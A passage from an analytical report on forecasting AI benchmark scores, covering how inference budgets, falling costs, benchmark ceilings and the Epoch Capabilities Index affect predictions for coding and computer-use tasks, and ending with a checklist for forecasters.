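A large budget is not enough to complete these tasks. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, and that every model failed on the most complex programs. According to Epoch AI's results quoted in Import AI (2026), the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Large budgets made this difference visible. On a benchmark with a $10 limit, both generations might have failed all the larger programs.

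The models had probably seen much of the original code in training, which may have raised their scores. Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt some programs with no sign of memorization and failed to rebuild others with signs of it.

### Predicting later results from earlier ones

Tests with very large budgets are expensive, so forecasters would benefit from predicting their results from shorter runs. The best evidence that this is possible comes from *EdgeBench*, published in July 2026 by ByteDance's AI research team, Seed. Five models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, worked for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, optimization, professional work, formal mathematics and games. The agents could test their work any number of times and submit it to a hidden grader for feedback.

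The average score followed an S-shaped curve, which the researchers call a log-sigmoid law:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1+(t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the best score reached by time $t$, and $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling it approaches. The score reaches half of that ceiling at $t_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $\beta$ makes the rise steeper. If $p$ is the score as a share of the ceiling, the log-odds of $p$ rise linearly with the logarithm of time.

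This curve, fitted to the first 6.5 hours, predicted the rest of the run with a typical error of less than one point for every model. That is less impressive given that average scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between the sixth hour and the twelfth. Still, the curve does better than a straight line on a logarithmic time axis. A straight line through Opus 4.8's scores at two hours (39.0) and six hours (48.1) reaches 53.8 at 12 hours, but the model scored 51.3.

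To explain the shape, the researchers treat each task as a network of parts, in which completing one part makes the connected parts easier. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to do. If $x$ is the completed share, then

$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta x(1-x),$$

and solving this equation gives the S-shaped curve. Time enters as a logarithm because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching. The fit is only weak support for this explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well.

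Early results predict later ones only on average. On a single task, an agent may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. The researchers also expect the law to fail when tasks have strong bottlenecks or take very different amounts of time. The curve fits runs of up to 72 hours, but the researchers fitted it to the full runs instead of predicting the later hours from the earlier ones.

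Many short runs can't replace a long one either. On 17 of the tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run, while the best of six separate two-hour attempts averaged 36.1. A forecaster who used the short attempts to estimate the 12-hour result would have guessed about seven points too low.

### No comparable results for computer use

None of this work shows how the trend in computer use depends on the budget. AISI compared human time with tokens only for hacking and software, and MirrorCode covers only coding. *EdgeBench* leaves out tasks whose main difficulty is visual, especially operating a graphical interface, to separate learning from perception. METR calculated its computer-use horizons from published scores and did not compare budgets. There are no time horizons by budget for medicine or office work either, although *EdgeBench* includes 19 professional tasks in its curves.

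The 60% steeper trend for hacking may not apply to computer use. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 rarely reached its step limit, so a higher limit would probably have barely changed its score. The budget could matter more for a future model that keeps working productively for longer.

### Rising budgets and falling prices

A larger budget reveals what a model can do, but it raises the cost of every use. Developers pay for training only once and can spread that cost over all their users. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* reports that, on the hardest problems in MATH, reinforcement learning raised the score by 6 points with the same amount of reasoning. Reasoning up to 30 times as long added another 28 points but raised the cost per use by the same factor.

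Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the cost of reaching a given level of performance soon falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but its total cost was still about a third of o4-mini's.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later. The paper's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so costs may fall at a different rate for agents that write software or operate a computer.

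Falling prices can also change the trend on a benchmark that limits spending in dollars. If the cost of rebuilding gotree fell 13-fold a year, it would drop from $251 to below a $10 limit in about 15 months. At 4.7-fold a year, it would take about two years. Rebuilding gotree would then look like a new ability on the benchmark, even though models had been able to do it for a year or more.

The price per token falls much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, the 20-fold larger token budget in AISI's comparison would take about six years to fall to the original budget's cost. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates a fall of 71% a year, which would reduce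 that time to about two and a half years. Zhu couldn't establish any fall in the price per completed task, but had data for too few models to test Roodman and Bye's estimate.

The available hardware also limits how many tokens can be produced. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, budgets could grow 20-fold in about two years if all the added capacity went to the same number of tasks.

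### Does more spending explain the trend?

Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that rising spending has driven part of METR's trend. He divided the cost of a task at the limit of a model's time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. For o3, this came to $350 per human hour, compared with about $120 for an engineer. If costs keep rising faster than horizons, a forecast based on METR's trend will predict abilities that are too expensive to use when they first appear. Ord calls the evidence moderate and notes that METR had only estimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

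A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, argues that Ord's method makes agents look too expensive. The method takes a budget large enough for the longest tasks a model solves and divides it by the model's shorter 50% time horizon. It implies that GPT-5 needs more than $10 for tasks of one to two hours, but the median successful run on such tasks cost $1.29. Across leading models, successful runs near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this share hasn't risen. Successful runs may be unusually cheap, but the share didn't trend upward when failed runs were included either.

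The reply also found that a spending limit barely changes the trend. Horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months whether spending was unlimited or capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost, and the cap made just as little difference to the trend in 80% horizons. AISI's much larger effect may be due to the kind of limit it used. At $120 an hour, 1/32 of the human cost is $3.75 for a one-hour task and $37.50 for a ten-hour task, so the limit grows with the task. AISI's smaller budget allowed 2.5 million tokens for either task. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* similarly distinguishes spending more relative to human cost from doing larger tasks. The type of task may also explain part of the disagreement, since the LessWrong analysis used software tasks and AISI used hacking tasks.

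## How can a forecaster use differences between task types without being misled?

A forecaster who believes that coding benefits more than computer use from inference-time compute might reason like this:

1. A tenfold increase in inference-time compute raises coding scores more than computer-use scores.
2. Models will use much more inference-time compute a year from now.
3. Coding scores will therefore rise more than computer-use scores over the year.

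The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The first premise describes what happens when only the budget grows, but the conclusion is about a year in which companies also release new models, developers improve scaffolds and maintainers revise benchmarks. The forecaster also has to assume that budgets will grow equally on both benchmarks, that other progress will help both equally, and that both have similar room to rise. The budgets clearly differed in 2025, when the official OSWorld result was chosen from ten attempts and the official SWE-bench Verified result came from one.

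### A forecast with two terms

A simple equation separates the effect of larger budgets from the effect of everything else:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,x + c\,t.$$

Here $p$ is the score at the end of the forecast period and $a$ is the log-odds of the starting score. The budget grows tenfold $x$ times, and each tenfold increase adds $b$ to the log-odds. Other progress, such as better training and tools, adds $c$ to the log-odds each month for $t$ months.

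The following example uses invented numbers. A benchmark starts at 20%, which is $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$ in log-odds. Over 12 months, the budget grows tenfold once, with $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.15$. The log-odds rise to

$$-1.39 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 12 = 0.91,$$

which is a score of 71%. The table shows how the forecast changes with other values of $b$ and $c$.

| Invented values | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from other progress | Forecast score |
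|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.15$ | 0.50 | 1.80 | 71% |
| $b = 0.25$, $c = 0.15$ | 0.25 | 1.80 | 66% |
| $b = 1$, $c = 0.15$ | 1.00 | 1.80 | 80% |
| $b = 0.5$, $c = 0.075$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 50% |

Halving or doubling $b$ changes the forecast by five to nine points, while halving $c$ lowers it by 21. Other progress matters more in this example because it adds 1.8 to the log-odds, while the larger budget adds only 0.5. The budget would have to grow about 4,000-fold in a year to add as much.

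The invented value of $b$ is close to some measured ones. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues gave GPT-5 ten attempts on OSWorld instead of one, its log-odds rose by 0.33. The preview version of o3 gained about 0.36 per tenfold increase in compute on ARC-AGI. In 2025, log-odds rose by about 0.10 a month on SWE-bench Verified and 0.18 on OSWorld, including the effect of larger budgets. At those rates, if coding had a $b$ of 0.5 and computer use had 0.3, the difference would equal only one or two months of progress for each tenfold increase in budget.

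Two invented benchmarks show how the original argument can fail. Suppose coding starts at 70%, with $b = 1$ and $c = 0.05$, and computer use starts at 20%, with $b = 0.25$ and $c = 0.15$. Coding gains four times as much from a tenfold increase in budget. But after a year with one such increase, coding rises 22 points to 92%, and computer use rises 46 points to 66%. Computer use also gains more in log-odds (2.05 against 1.60), so its lower starting score doesn't fully explain its larger rise.

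If both budgets grow equally, coding gains more in log-odds only when

$$(b_{\text{coding}} - b_{\text{computer}})\,x > (c_{\text{computer}} - c_{\text{coding}})\,t.$$

In this example, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 1.2. Computer use would come out ahead over 12 months if its other progress exceeded coding's by more than 0.0625 a month.

The equation is only a rough guide because it adds the two effects as if they were independent, but training can change how well a model uses a large budget. The equation also assumes that $b$ stays the same at every budget, although gains from repeated attempts level off once the only tasks left are ones the model never solves. Forecasters can't separate $b$ from $c$ using published scores, because newer models usually also had larger budgets. They need results for one model at several budgets to estimate $b$, and for successive models at the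 same budget to estimate $c$.

### Correcting the inputs

A benchmark with faulty tasks can make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before it stopped using the benchmark. That is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the highest attainable score was 100%, but 1.25 if it was 83.6%, as OpenAI's audit would imply if no model could pass the faulty tasks. A forecaster can correct for this by dividing both the starting score and the forecast by the highest attainable score before calculating log-odds. With a ceiling of 85%, the first invented forecast falls from 71% to 64%. Later models scored above 83.6%, so trying several ceilings is safer than relying on one audit.

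New training can matter more than a difference in $b$. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's reported scores rose by 27.7 points on OSWorld-Verified and by 2.1 on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder, describing work by Epoch AI, also reports that changing only the scaffold can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11%. Forecasters should therefore estimate $c$ separately for each benchmark and find out which skills companies are currently training. A company that has just begun to train its models on computer use may progress much faster there than the past trend suggests.

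A benchmark's name can also be a poor guide to its tasks. Epoch AI found that agents can complete about 45% of OSWorld tasks wholly or largely with commands and scripts. Suppose, using invented values, that $b$ is 1 for coding and 0.25 for real computer use. If 45% of the tasks in a computer-use benchmark respond like coding, its average $b$ is about 0.59, and the difference from coding shrinks from 0.75 to 0.41. A forecaster can roughly estimate the mix by reading a random sample of tasks.

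A benchmark's rules can prevent a model from using the extra compute. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures after reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML V2, which requires a model to write working code in at most five attempts and without external tools. Epoch AI suggests these limits may explain the difference, although it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data and could have missed an acceleration. WeirdML tests coding, so a forecaster who relied only on the claim about coding would have expected faster progress on it.

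The forecaster should therefore set $x$ to the growth in compute that the rules allow. With a fixed token budget, $x$ is zero, and the budget can also flatten the past trend from which the forecaster estimates $c$. With a fixed dollar limit, $x$ depends on prices. If the price per token falls by 40% a year, as Zhu estimates, the same money buys 1.7 times as many tokens after a year. Since $x$ is measured in factors of ten, this growth makes it about 0.22, which adds only 0.11 to the log-odds when $b = 0.5$.

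A starting score may already include the gain the forecaster expects from a larger budget, as o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified probably did. If the 20% in the first invented example already came from the larger budget, $x$ is zero and the forecast falls from 71% to 60%. The same double counting happens when $c$ comes from a trend in published scores, because budgets were growing along with the scores. A forecaster who uses such a trend should add a budget term only for budget growth above the past rate.

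The value of $b$ can also change between model generations. In the experiments by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained more from long attempts on FrontierMath than older ones but tended to gain less from parallel attempts. A value of $b$ from last year's models could therefore be too low for longer attempts and too high for parallel ones. Forecasters should take $b$ from the newest model available, using the kind of scaling they expect people to use, and also try at least half and double that value.

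### Forecasting from general capability

A forecaster can also set task types aside, forecast models' general capability, and convert that forecast into a score on each benchmark. This works if the same models tend to do well on every benchmark. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

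For a one-year forecast, these correlations overstate how similar benchmarks are. A comparison that includes both GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025 will show strong agreement, because almost any test would rank Claude higher. Rankings of models released in the same year may differ much more between benchmarks. Even when two benchmarks rank models in the same order, their scores may rise at different speeds.

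The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they first applied to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that each model has a single level of capability $C$ and each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, with

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha(C-D).$$

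A model whose capability $C$ equals a benchmark's difficulty $D$ scores 50%. When the slope $\alpha$ is steep, a small improvement in capability raises the score a lot. Fitting $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

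This is closely related to the two-term equation, because when capability rises steadily, so do the log-odds on each benchmark, at a rate that depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI estimates that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. The invented $c$ of 0.15 a month would therefore fit a benchmark whose log-odds rise by about 0.13 for each ECI point.

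Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on six benchmarks more accurately when they first predicted a general capability score and then converted it to a benchmark score. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they extended each benchmark's own trend over time. None of the six benchmarks tests agents, so the improvement may be smaller for coding agents or computer use.

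### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra used the ECI for her 2026 forecasts, published on Planned Obsolescence. In January, the best model had an ECI of 154, and the top value had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 169, almost exactly on trend. For every benchmark in the index that was far from saturation, she forecast the score that an ECI of 169 would imply. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, that was about 85%, which she lowered to 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top.

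The forecast for the index has held up well. Using data up to September, Epoch AI puts the trend at 169.9 for the end of 2026, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a value of 166, and two newer models have since moved to the top. By contrast, Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for software soon looked too low, because METR estimated about 12 hours for a model released in early February. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra then guessed that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

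Converting the index into scores on particular benchmarks has worked less well. Epoch AI now puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's lower three tiers at 43% and adjusts scores as if the maximum were 57%. On that version, Cotra's 80% would be unattainable, and the best score at the end of 2025, 40.7%, was already 71% of the maximum.

For the fourth and hardest tier, the error runs in the other direction, with the forecast too low. In January, an ECI of 169 implied a score of about 85% on the easier tiers, so it should have implied less on the fourth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on that tier for a model with an ECI of only 166. Part of the difference probably comes from corrected problems, since 40% of the original fourth-tier problems had errors. The rest may reflect unusually fast progress in mathematics.

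### Weaknesses of the index

Forecasts that extend the index's past trend can miss a change in the pace of progress, including one caused by inference-time compute. Before reasoning models, the top ECI rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to the end of 2025 gives about 141, but the best model by then had reached 155. That 14-point error equals a full year of progress at the newer pace. Forecasters who had noticed how much reasoning models gained from extra computation could have expected some of the faster progress, although those models were also trained differently.

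The index also includes some of the gains from larger inference budgets. If a benchmark has results for the same model at several reasoning settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. Someone who forecasts a score from the ECI trend and then adds the full effect of a larger budget therefore counts part of the gain twice.

A single number can't represent every difference between models. Ho and colleagues found that their equation underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They see this as weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on tasks that combine text with other media.

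Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyzes the same kind of data and finds that one general component accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second component, which is only borderline significant, separates models that are good at agent tasks, including OSWorld and simulated office work, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Earlier Claude models score highest on it. SWE-bench Verified isn't among the benchmarks that contribute most to this component, so it gives little reason to treat coding and computer use as opposites.

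It isn't clear why scores rise together. A single underlying ability may improve performance on many tasks, or developers may be improving separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. Both explanations fit past scores about equally well, but they lead to different forecasts. If the second explanation is right, a company that stopped investing in computer use would see progress there slow even if its models kept improving at mathematics. Epoch AI considers the existence of the second component slight evidence for this explanation.

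ECI also has more practical weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that developers can raise a model's ECI above its true capability by training for particular benchmarks, while a highly specialized model can get a low value. Values also shift as new results arrive. The same Gemini 3 Pro model had an ECI of 154 in January and 153 in September. Estimates for new, difficult benchmarks are especially uncertain. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overstates the difficulty of these benchmarks because most models still score close to zero. If so, forecasts based on these estimates will be too low.

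A high ECI also doesn't guarantee good results outside benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard for an employee.

### When differences between tasks are worth using

Ignoring task types also makes forecasts less accurate, because some of the measured differences are large. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores rose by 11.7 points on FrontierMath and 0.1 on HealthBench per tenfold increase in budget. A forecaster who used the average for both would be wrong by almost six points on each. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain, but even half of it would far exceed the HealthBench gain.

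Differences between fields also remain among the newest models. Epoch AI calculates separate versions of the index for some fields, on the same scale as the general one. GPT-6 Astra has a value of 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Lee. At 14 points a year, the six-point difference equals about five months of progress. Claude Fable 5.1 has a lower general value than GPT-6 Astra but a higher one in software, at 167. Most forecasting questions are about the best score by any model, so the relevant difference between mathematics and software is three points at most, or less than three months of progress.

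Cotra's later review also found uneven progress. By August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), mathematics was well ahead of her January forecasts, while video and everyday logistics were roughly on track. She thought agents might already be able to organize a child's birthday party, but only with a better scaffold and more spending on inference than the party would justify. A forecast based only on the general trend would have missed how much faster mathematics was improving than the other tasks.

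It works best to start from general capability and then adjust for a measured difference, adjusting less when the evidence is weak. Suppose the general forecast is the 71% in the first example, and one small experiment suggests that $b$ is 1 instead of 0.5. A forecaster who gives the experiment half weight would use 0.75 for $b$, which raises the forecast to 76%. That five-point change is smaller than the typical error in the tests by Pimpale and colleagues, so the forecaster should move the median a little and keep a wide range around it.

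The adjustment for the difference between coding and computer use should be small. Choosing among several attempts removed a similar share of failures on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, and nobody has measured both kinds of task with the same models and budgets. A known change in training or a score close to the ceiling is a better reason to change either forecast.

### A checklist

Before changing a forecast because one type of task suits inference-time compute, a forecaster should:

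1. Read a sample of the benchmark's tasks and check that they require the skill in its name.
2. Estimate the highest attainable score and compare the starting score with it.
3. Find out how many attempts and how much compute produced the starting score, and whether the final score will follow the same rules.
4. Work out how much the budget can grow under the limits on tokens, steps, attempts and cost.
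5. Look for a scaling curve from a current model with a similar scaffold. Without one, assume that both types of task respond equally.
6. Estimate recent progress at a fixed budget, and check whether companies have changed what they train for.
7. Compare the result with a forecast from general capability, without counting budget growth twice.
8. Halve and double the assumed effect of compute. If the order of the two benchmarks changes, don't bet much on either one rising faster.
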